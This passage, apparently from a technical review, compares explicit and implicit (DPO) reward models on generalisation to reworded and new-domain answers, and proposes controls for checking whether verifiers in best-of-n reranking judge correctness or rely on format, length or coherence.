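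The simple-verifier hypothesis is about data, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the experiment, 1,000 comparisons were enough to bring both kinds of model close to 100% on this task, so the implicit model might still have been behind after 100 comparisons. But the result contradicts the claim that a model that ranks answers through a policy must first learn to generate good ones. If explicit models need less data, there must be another reason, at least on tasks like this.

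### What one training step does to each score

Razin and colleagues looked for that explanation in the mathematics of training. They asked how one training step on a preferred and a rejected answer changes the score of some other answer that isn't in the training data. To keep the formulas manageable, they assumed that training changes only the final layer and leaves the hidden states alone. For an explicit reward model, the change is

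$$\text{change in explicit score} = c \, \langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

where h is the hidden state at the end of each answer and c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on how well the model already ranks the training pair. The new answer's score rises if its hidden state is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. The words matter only through the hidden states, which often capture meaning, so an answer can benefit from the step without sharing a single word with the preferred answer.

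For an implicit reward model, the change depends on every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer:

$$\text{change in implicit score} = c' \Bigl( \sum_{k,l} \rho^{+}_{k,l} \langle h_k, h^{+}_l \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho^{-}_{k,l} \langle h_k, h^{-}_l \rangle \Bigr)$$

Here k runs over the tokens of the new answer and l over those of the preferred (+) or rejected (−) answer. Each h is the hidden state just before the token in question, and c′ is another positive number. The formula resembles the explicit one except for the weights ρ, which depend on the tokens themselves:

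$$\rho_{k,l} = [\text{same token}] - P(k \text{ in place of } l) - P(l \text{ in place of } k) + \text{overlap}$$

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The next two terms are the probabilities that the policy gives to each token in the other's position. The overlap measures how similar the policy's predictions are in the two positions. It is calculated by multiplying each vocabulary token's probabilities in the two positions and adding up the results.

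If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive and the implicit model behaves much like the explicit one. If they differ, ρ can be negative, especially when each token would fit well in the other's position, as synonyms would. As a result, a training step can lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred answer but uses different words.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose the possible answers to a question are "yes", "certainly", "no" and "nope", each a single token, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. One training step prefers "yes" to "no". For the explicit model, suppose the hidden states have one component that represents agreement, with values of 1, 0.9, −1 and −0.8 for the four answers, and that "yes" and "no" differ in nothing else. The changes, leaving out the constants c and c′, are:

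| Answer | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Certainly | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| No | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Nope | −1.6 | −0.2 |

Both models learn to rank "yes" above "no", but only the explicit model also learns to rank "certainly" above "nope". The implicit model's scores for "certainly" and "nope" fall by the same amount, so the two answers remain tied.

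Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens when the training answers are one token long and only the final layer changes. An implicit reward model then gets exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of single-token answers that never appeared in training, however long it trains. The final layer has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, so training on a comparison between "yes" and "no" changes the rows for those two tokens but not the rows for "certainly" and "nope". An explicit reward model uses one set of weights for all answers, so what it learns from one pair can apply to another if the hidden states represent how the answers are similar.

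This is an extreme case, because real answers are long and consist mostly of common words that appear in the training data. The theorem also applies only to new answers. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit reward models can generalise well to new prompts if the answers stay the same.

### Rewording the answers

Razin and colleagues tested whether the effect survives when training changes the whole network, using prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that express agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained reward models on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models, and then tested them on reworded answers, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward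 nope" for disagreement.

Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On the reworded answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, for both old and new prompts. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the implicit models had learned something that made them prefer the wrong answers.

The choice of phrases may explain why the result is so extreme. Both new ways to agree start with "My", and in the training data only rejected answers start with "My". An implicit model that has learned to make "My" an unlikely first word will give the reworded agreements a low score before it reaches the word that expresses agreement. Razin and colleagues describe this kind of reliance on wording, and the explicit models avoided it although they trained on the same phrases. But the test used only two new phrases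 on each side, so different phrases could have produced a score much closer to 50%, or above it.

Difficulty of generation could hardly have held the implicit model back in this test, because writing "yes" is about as easy as any task a language model can face. Yet the difference between the two kinds of reward model was almost as large as it could be. There was no such difference on Hamiltonian cycles, where generation is very hard. Every route in the Hamiltonian cycle test used the same ten labels, so a model that relied on familiar tokens wasn't at a disadvantage.

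### Six models on chat, mathematics and code

Razin and colleagues then ran a larger comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat answers, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Both kinds used the same learning rate and fitted over 99% of the training pairs, so a failure to learn the training data can't explain a difference in test accuracy. *RMGAP*, a benchmark from 2026, also places a DPO model below explicit reward models, but those models weren't trained on the same data.

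For the chat tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers with as few of the original words as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of model ranked correctly, averaged over the six models and three runs of each.

| Test answers | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
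|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| Maths, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Code, RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on chat, the explicit model beat the implicit one on the original and paraphrased answers in all 18 comparisons. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording. They give the same explanation for the difference on ordinary chat answers, because new answers of a familiar kind still use different words from the training answers.

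The paraphrase results are weaker evidence than this suggests. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 percentage points and the implicit models' by 6.7, so the gap between them barely changed. The implicit models did lose a larger share of their lead over guessing (46% against 26%). But translation into French, which changes nearly every word, lowered the explicit models' scores by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3.0. If reliance on particular tokens were the whole explanation, we would expect translation to hurt the implicit models more.

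The results after training on mathematics support the account much better. The implicit models ranked 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly but were close to guessing on the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, while the explicit models were nearly perfect on both. Implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7% on the same RewardBench pairs, 22 points higher than those trained on mathematics. This gap would make sense if the models trained on mathematics had learned features of the wording peculiar to RewardMATH. However, the two mathematics sets come from different sources, so they may differ in more than wording.

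The advantage often reverses in an unfamiliar domain. After training on chat, the implicit models averaged 72.0% on the mathematics and code tests, compared with 62.1% for the explicit models. The implicit models also did better on code after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Their account explains why explicit models might lose their advantage when the subject changes, since hidden states that help to compare chat answers may be little use for comparing programs. It doesn't explain why implicit models should do better.

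This seems to conflict with the finding by Lin and colleagues that explicit models nearly always did better on unfamiliar datasets. One possible reason is that the datasets in that study were more alike. Moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles changes the subject and vocabulary but not the task, whereas moving from chat to code changes what makes an answer good.

The reversal also counts against Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that explicit models do better on unfamiliar answers because they already do better on familiar ones. In the six-model study, the explicit models were about 11 points better on familiar chat answers but about 10 points worse on average in new domains, so their advantage in judging chat evidently doesn't extend to judging in general.

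### Ruling out two other differences

An explicit reward model uses only the hidden state at the end of an answer, while an implicit one depends on the hidden states before every token. This might make implicit scores less reliable, since a state halfway through an answer can't reflect how the answer ends. To check, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that used the average of the answer's hidden states. They also trained an implicit model from the same starting point without a reference policy. Both variants showed much the same pattern as the standard versions.

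In the summarisation experiment, by contrast, removing the reference policy eliminated most of the difference between DPO and the explicit model. But Razin and colleagues counted correctly ranked pairs, while the summarisation measure also depends on how far apart a model's scores are. The reference policy may therefore affect the spread of the scores more than their order, although the studies also used different data and models.

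A third kind of reward model helps to locate the problem. Razin and colleagues asked a language model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like an implicit score, this is a token probability from the model's output layer. But the answer is part of the question, so the model doesn't have to assign a probability to the answer's own words. This model ranked all the reworded agreements and disagreements correctly. After training on mathematics, it scored 91.8% on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, where the implicit models scored close to chance.

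The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words, rather than from using token probabilities in general. This fits the wording explanation, but it would also fit one based on generation, because a model that answers "Yes" or "No" doesn't have to learn to write the answer it is judging.

### What each account can explain

The simple-verifier hypothesis concerns policies more than ranking, so the two accounts only partly overlap. The table compares both with the main findings so far.

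| Finding | Generation is harder to learn | Implicit scores follow wording |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit models rank new summaries and chat answers better | Explains it | Explains it |
| Implicit models rank Hamiltonian cycles just as well | Conflicts with it | Explains it |
| Rewording "yes" and "no" reverses implicit rankings | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
| Translation hurts explicit models more | Doesn't explain it | Conflicts with it |
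| Implicit models often do better in a new domain | Doesn't explain it | Explains it only in part |
| A small reward model selects summaries as well as a large one | Explains it | Has no clear prediction |
| An online round adds little for two-word summaries | Explains it | Has no clear prediction |
| An online round adds nothing under ROUGE-L | Explains it | Explains it |

As the last row shows, the account based on wording also predicts that the explicit model's advantage will shrink or disappear in the ROUGE-L test. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a score that follows the wording is no longer at a disadvantage to an explicit model that tends to treat synonyms alike. This may be surprising, because Swamy and colleagues designed the test to support or refute the simple-verifier hypothesis.

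The result for two-word summaries is harder to interpret. Two good summaries this short may have no words in common, which should make an implicit model's reliance on wording a serious weakness. But after training on tens of thousands of posts, the model would have seen most of the likely words many times. Until someone measures how well both kinds of reward model rank two-word summaries, this result favours the simple-verifier hypothesis, though the doubts about how varied the candidates were still apply.

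The evidence on ranking favours Razin and colleagues' explanation. There was no difference between explicit and implicit models on a task where generation is very hard, and a very large one on a task where generation is very easy. We would expect the opposite if the difficulty of generation explained the difference. The translation results show that wording can't be the only factor, and Razin and colleagues also expect that there are others.

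Part of the simple-verifier hypothesis could still be true. An explicit reward model adds one layer to a network whose hidden states already represent much of what an answer means, so a good reward may be a simple function of those states that can be learned from few comparisons. If so, Swamy and colleagues would be right that the explicit model learns a simple function quickly, but wrong about why the implicit model doesn't. Shi and colleagues constructed an example in which they proved that a reward model can need less data than DPO, but Razin and colleagues object that the proof relies on an unusual kind of reward model and on a training method tailored to the true reward.

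### From better ranking to better writing

Neither the Hamiltonian-cycle test nor the paraphrase test measured whether a reward model improves a policy. In slides about the paper, Razin and colleagues suggest that their results help to explain why an explicit reward model followed by reinforcement learning often does much better than DPO. This is plausible. Suppose the human comparisons favour summaries that mention the main problem in a post. A DPO policy may learn to favour the particular phrases used to mention it in the training data. An explicit reward model that has learned the more general preference can rank new summaries that mention the problem in other words, and training on those rankings teaches the policy to apply the preference more widely.

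But Tang and colleagues found, when they compared policies, that better ranking doesn't guarantee better writing. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a similar result on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chat answers. As a DPO policy moved further from its reference policy, it kept getting better at ranking pairs it hadn't trained on, but its win rate against the reference policy rose and then fell. In a run that used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, the learned reward and the win rate rose together. Before its decline, though, the DPO policy had a higher win rate than the reinforcement learning policy at a comparable distance from the reference policy.

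The decline can't be due to worse ranking of the dataset's pairs, because that ranking was still improving. The policy may have become worse at ranking its own new answers, which would fit the surface-wording explanation, or it may have moved probability to poor answers that the dataset doesn't cover. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened.

In the six-model study, explicit models also scored the two answers in a pair further apart than implicit models did, relative to the overall spread of each model's scores. Larger differences can speed up reinforcement learning, but they can't explain the summarisation result. As Swamy and colleagues point out in the later version of their paper, the DPO loss uses only the label showing which answer ranked higher, not the raw scores.

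### An experiment to separate the accounts

The Hamiltonian-cycle and paraphrase tests differ in both the difficulty of generation and the novelty of the wording. A better experiment would vary the two independently. The hard task could again be finding a Hamiltonian cycle, and the easy task could be listing all the points in the same networks in a fixed order, such as lowest number to highest. For both tasks, half of the test answers would use the labels from training and half would use new ones, such as "three" instead of "3".

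If the difficulty of generation matters, the explicit model should have a larger advantage on cycles than on ordered lists, whichever labels the test uses. If wording matters, it should have a larger advantage with the new labels, however hard the task. Both effects could appear together, and the design would show how large each one is. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with, say, 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 comparisons, because a difference in how much data the models need wouldn't show if both scored 98%. They would also need wrong answers that are equally hard to spot in both tasks.

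This would settle only the question about ranking. For policies, a natural test is to paraphrase the answers in the human comparisons several times, keep the original labels, and train a DPO policy offline on the enlarged dataset. If the policy learns phrases instead of meanings, training on many wordings of each preference should recover much of the benefit of an online round without any reward model. The simple-verifier hypothesis gives no reason to expect this, because paraphrasing leaves DPO searching the same set of policies. A control run could use the same number of paraphrases with labels from the explicit reward model, to show whether those labels add anything beyond the varied wording.

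## Checking what the reward model responds to

Reranking can improve results even if the reward model doesn't check whether each answer is right for its prompt. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem tend to be complete, to end in the requested format and to agree with other solutions. A verifier that detected only these features would still pick correct answers more often than chance. That may be good enough for a product, but it would be poor evidence that checking is easier than writing, because the verifier wouldn't be checking whether the solutions were correct.

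Researchers can look for these shortcuts by changing one part of the experiment at a time. Some of the controls below have published results, and others are only proposals.

### Other ways to choose from the same candidates

The simplest control keeps the candidates and replaces the reward model with a selection method that needs less compute. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applied this control to reward models that had learned from expert solutions. The good examples in training were the expert solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reached the same final answer. The bad examples were the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors.

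The experiments used three language models, three sets of questions (school mathematics, medicine and a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU-Pro) and three versions of the reward model. Taking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates beat a random choice from the same 16 in 26 of the 27 combinations. The median gain was 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for a language model that was right only 38% of the time. The smallest of the 26 gains was 0.1 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

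Beating random choice shows only that the scores aren't noise. For a harder test, Fanconi and colleagues took candidates from models trained only to imitate the expert solutions, so the reward model had no part in producing them. The table shows gains over random choice, in percentage points, for one reward model and Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where random choice was right 70.1% of the time. The weighted vote adds up the reward scores of all candidates with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

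| Candidates | Policy's log-probability | Majority vote | Reward model | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

Choosing candidates by the policy's log-probability helped little, so the reward model was not just measuring the policy's confidence in its own text. Majority voting can't help with two candidates, because two votes either agree or tie, but with five it had overtaken the reward model. The results were similar across 18 combinations of policy, dataset and reward model. The reward model beat majority voting in all 18 with two candidates, but lost to it in 13 with 16 candidates.

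With 16 candidates, majority voting can often improve results as much as the reward model does, even though it uses only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. The weighted vote's lead over the plain vote is therefore a better measure of what the reward model adds. With 16 candidates, this lead was positive in 15 of the 18 combinations but averaged only 0.8 points.

The gains with two candidates show that the reward model has information that counting those candidates can't supply. It may still have learned to recognise the answers that a policy gives most often. Researchers could check this by testing the reward model on pairs of candidates whose final answers are equally common in a large sample.

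Baselines can also show that a verifier makes results worse. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used many verifiers to score one fixed set of candidates, so differences in accuracy must come from the verifiers. On 500 problems from MATH, going from 32 to 128 candidates raised accuracy from 65.2% to 70.2% with the verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but lowered it from 38.8% to 33.8% with EurusPRM-Stage1. The main comparison doesn't include random choice, but in another experiment in the paper, single solutions to these problems were right 47% of the time. If the same policy generated those candidates, EurusPRM-Stage1 did worse than a random pick.

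### Removing or swapping the question

A verifier needs the question to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much public reward models for mathematics rely on the question. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or put random numbers in it. In other tests, they kept the question and removed part of the solution.

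Removing the question changed the scores least. Removing all the reasoning and leaving only the final answer changed them much more. Putting random numbers in the question also had a large effect, especially on GSM8K.

But a large change in scores need not affect reranking, which uses only their order. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for other answers to the same prompt, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. Yet when they kept the top-scoring 30% of answers from a whole dataset, the subtraction made the selected answers less helpful with all six of their main reward models.

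Accuracy after selection is therefore the more relevant measure, and Xu and colleagues also report it. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for a weak policy (Llama-3.2 1B, 8 candidates) and a strong one (Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 16 candidates), each with a different reward model.

| What the reward model saw | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 24.8% | 64.4% |
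| Question and whole solution | 35.2% | 67.4% |
| Whole solution, no question | 32.2% | 67.2% |
| Whole solution, another problem's question | 24.0% | 64.7% |
| Question, second half of solution | 32.2% | 66.4% |
| Question, first half of solution | 32.6% | 64.5% |

With the question removed from the reward model's input, reranking kept about 70% of its gain for the weak policy and nearly all of it for the strong one. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and much less whether it solves the problem. However, replacing the question with a wrong one removed almost the entire gain, so the scores must depend on the question. For the weak policy, removing half of the solution reduced the gain about as much as removing the question, so these results don't clearly show that the reasoning matters more than the question.

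Removing the question probably understates how much it matters, because a solution often reveals much of the question. The correct solution to the problem about Andy's walk doubles 50 and subtracts the result from 140, so it contains both numbers in the question, and a reward model could detect an arithmetic error in such a solution without seeing the question. Swapping in a different question probably overstates how much the question matters, because every candidate is then wrong. All of them should score close to zero, and the order of such scores may be arbitrary.

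Sorting the wrong solutions by type of mistake would help. The solution about Tim's streaming bundle is internally consistent, and only the word "each" in the question shows that the price is wrong. If a reward model compares solutions with questions, removing the question should lower its accuracy mostly on mistakes like this one.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use a wider range of substitute prompts, which researchers could adapt for reranking. These include a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", random prompts of about the same length, the most similar prompts in the dataset, and paraphrases of the original. If a random prompt ruins the ranking but a similar one doesn't, the reward model's scores may depend only on whether the answer is on topic.

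### Writing new questions for the same answers

Removing or swapping a question gives the reward model an unnatural input. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this by using sensible new prompts that change which answer is best. It starts with four answers to the same request, written in different styles, such as more or less formal, technical or long. A language model then writes a prompt to suit each answer. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

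Each of the four answers is best for exactly one of the four prompts. A verifier that ignored the prompt would choose the same answer for all four and be right 25% of the time. A general preference for long or formal answers can't raise the score.

Qwen3-235B, a large language model prompted to rank the four answers, was the best of 24 verifiers and chose the right answer 49.3% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached 49.2%. Both clearly use the prompt but still choose the wrong answer about half the time.

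Zhou and Li also worded each prompt three ways. The Skywork model ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings in 58% of cases, while the large prompted model did so in 16%. The two models are about equally accurate on average, but the prompted model's ranking depends far more on how the user phrases the request.

One prompted model that scored each answer separately got 20%, which is below chance. Ties may explain this, because the benchmark counts a tie for first place as a failure, and a verifier that gives whole-number scores will often produce ties. A reranking study should state how it breaks ties, since a rule such as always taking the first tied candidate can affect the results.

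The benchmark tests whether scores follow a request for a certain style, and Zhou and Li deliberately kept wrong answers out of it. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so some prompts may suit another answer almost as well as the intended one. The same design could also test correctness. Suppose Andy walks 50 metres to school and goes straight on to the market, covering 140 metres in all, and the question asks how far the market is from the school. The answer is now 90, so the previously wrong candidate is correct. If a reward model's scores depend on the question, its top-scoring candidate should change too.

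### Changing the instructions to the verifier

A prompted verifier's judgments also depend on how it is asked. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models check their own GSM8K answers in three ways. In the multiple-choice version, the score was the probability of the word "Correct". In the other two, the model explained its reasoning and then gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The table shows selection gains in percentage points. The last column is for answers that passed all three checks.

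| Model | Multiple choice | Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning, then score | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.5B | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 7B | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 72B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The 1.5B model gained four times as much from multiple choice as from reasoning followed by a verdict. It gained more than twice as much as the 72B model with multiple choice, but about half as much with reasoning followed by a verdict. Which model has the larger generation-verification gap may therefore depend on the verification prompt.

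The comparison isn't quite fair, because the three methods don't discard the same share of answers. Multiple choice used a quantile of the scores as its cut-off, which always removes many answers, while a yes-or-no verdict or the lenient cut-off of 8 out of 10 might not. Some of the advantage of multiple choice may come from this stricter selection. Researchers could test this by keeping the same share of answers with every method.

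Verifiers that compare two answers need another control, because the order of the answers can affect which one they choose. Song and colleagues found that their models chose the first answer 56% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across models and rounds. They didn't consider this a serious bias, but some models must have been well above the average. Running each comparison in both orders would cancel most of the bias.

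### Credit for the answer format

A policy can also seem to improve at mathematics when it has only learned where to write the answer. Song and colleagues noticed this when they trained models on filtered solutions the models had generated. After one round, the 7B and 14B Qwen-1.5 models were more accurate than the filtered solutions they were trained on, so filtering couldn't explain the whole improvement.

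An exact-match grader counts an answer only if it appears in the required format, while a flexible grader also accepts it elsewhere in the text. The two graders gave different scores before training but matching scores after the first round, because the models had started to use the required format for answers they could already produce.

Reranking can also raise a score by improving only the format. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time and, independently, uses the required format 80% of the time. It scores 48% under an exact-match grader. A verifier that picks candidates based only on format raises this to about 60%. A flexible grader would show none of this 12-point gain, so grading every answer both ways exposes the problem with almost no extra work.

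### Balancing and shuffling the labels

A verifier that only recognises easy questions is useless for reranking, but it can still look accurate. Suppose 9 of 10 candidate answers to an easy question are right, and 1 of 10 to a hard question. The verifier gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts 9 of the 10 correct answers and rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones. If each question instead had five correct and five wrong candidates, the verifier would accept half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the same as guessing.

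Fanconi and colleagues attribute their reranking gains to a large difference between the average rewards of correct and incorrect solutions on MMLU-Pro. That comparison pools all the questions, so some of the difference may reflect how easy the questions were. The gains over random choice are better evidence because they come from choosing among answers to the same question.

Evaluations should also report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, as *Variation in Verification* does, because a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the answers are right. Balanced test sets are useful for diagnosis but don't predict the gain from reranking in practice, which depends on how often the policy is right.

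Shuffling the labels tests whether the gain from reranking depends on what the reward model learned from them. If researchers randomly reassign the labels "right" and "wrong" among the answers to each question and then train a new reward model, it can't learn from the labels which answers are better. Any gain that remains must come from something else, such as a tendency the starting model already had or a leak of test answers. Researchers should repeat the test a few times, because a reward model trained on random labels may favour long answers in one run and short answers in the next.

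The shuffling has to happen within each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski swapped the average ratings of different prompts but kept the differences between answers to the same prompt. Compared with correct averages, this lowered the quality of answers selected across the whole dataset by 0.078 rating points, but best-of-four quality by only 0.021, a drop that could be due to chance.

Adding some wrong labels is a milder test than shuffling all of them. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulated this label noise in mathematics. A verifier that classified solutions directly was sensitive to the noise, while one that wrote out its reasoning and then judged the whole solution was robust.

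The choice of labels can also make a reward model rely less on format. When Fanconi and colleagues labelled expert solutions good and the policy's solutions bad, the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18. Labelling the policy's solutions by whether they reached the expert's answer raised it to 0.47. Adding expert solutions with altered numbers or symbols, which look like expert work but contain errors, raised it to 0.54. With these changes, the reward's correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11, and the gain from reranking grew from 4 to 18 points. The policy also changed after the first step, but its accuracy stayed about the same from then on, and most of the growth in the gain, from 8 to 18 points, came after that step.

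### Matching length and wording

A solution's length can affect its score even if nobody intended it to. Some verifiers judge each step of a solution and use the lowest step score as the overall score. Suppose such a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, each independently. A correct solution with 10 steps then passes 82% of the time, but one with 50 steps passes only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that errors accumulate this way in theory and in their experiments. They gave this as one reason why a verifier that wrote out a check of each step did poorly on a wide range of subjects, although it had done well in mathematics.

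A simple baseline is to always choose the longest candidate, or always the shortest. A stricter control pairs each right candidate with a wrong one of similar length and the same format. If the reward model does no better than guessing on these pairs, it was probably relying on length or format.

Researchers can also reword the candidates without changing their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the term *preference instability* for cases where some meaning-preserving change reverses a reward model's preference between two answers. A single unusual rewording is enough to fail this standard, so for reranking it is more useful to know how often an ordinary paraphrase changes which candidate wins.

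### A protocol for one study

These controls can fit into one study of a policy and a reward model. The researchers might take 2,000 mathematics problems, draw 16 candidates for each, and use the same candidates throughout. If exactly one of two selection methods is right on 20% of the problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 percentage point. With 500 problems it would be 2 points, which is as large as many of the effects in question.

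The table lists the controls in order of how much work they take, starting with the least. Running them in this order can save work, because if the gain turns out to come entirely from format, the remaining controls are unnecessary.

| Control | Expected if the reward model judges the answers | Warning sign | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grade with exact and flexible matching | Similar gain with both | Gain only with exact matching | Published for self-training, proposed for reranking |
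| 2. Choose at random, by log-probability, by length and by majority vote | Reward model beats the first three and improves the vote | A cheaper rule does as well | Published, except for length |
| 3. Balance right and wrong candidates, and report both acceptance rates | Accepts more right than wrong answers to the same question | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing | Separate rates published, balancing proposed |
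| 4. Match length and format | Most of the gain remains | Gain disappears | Proposed |
| 5. Remove the question, then swap it | Removal hurts most when the mistake is a misreading | Neither change matters | Published, except for the split by type of mistake |
| 6. Edit the question so that another candidate is right | Choice follows the edit | Choice stays the same | Published for style, proposed for correctness |
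| 7. Retrain with labels shuffled within each question | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Proposed |

In step 5, all candidates for a problem should get the same substitute question. Otherwise their scores could differ because of the questions rather than the solutions.

In an invented example, random choice is right 40% of the time, majority voting 52%, the reward model 58% and the weighted vote 61%. The reward model's accuracy drops to 51% without the question and to 41% with the wrong one. When an edit makes another candidate right, the reward model usually switches to it, and shuffled labels bring accuracy back to 40%. The reward model therefore uses the question when scoring answers, and it adds 9 points to majority voting. Removing the question takes away only 7 of the reward model's 18 points over random choice, but the other 11 may also depend on the question, because the solutions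 may reveal much of what it asked.

Now suppose the reward model is still right 58% of the time, but so are majority voting and the weighted vote, and removing the question lowers the reward model's accuracy only to 57%. Then it is probably picking coherent solutions with common answers. If its choices also stay the same when the question changes, there is little reason to say it is checking the solutions.

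A third possibility is that the reward model passes the first six tests but still reaches 55% with shuffled labels. Most of its ability must then have come from a source other than the labels. The starting model may already have been able to judge mathematics, or the test problems may have been in its training data. The researchers could tell these two explanations apart by repeating the study on problems written after the starting model's training ended.
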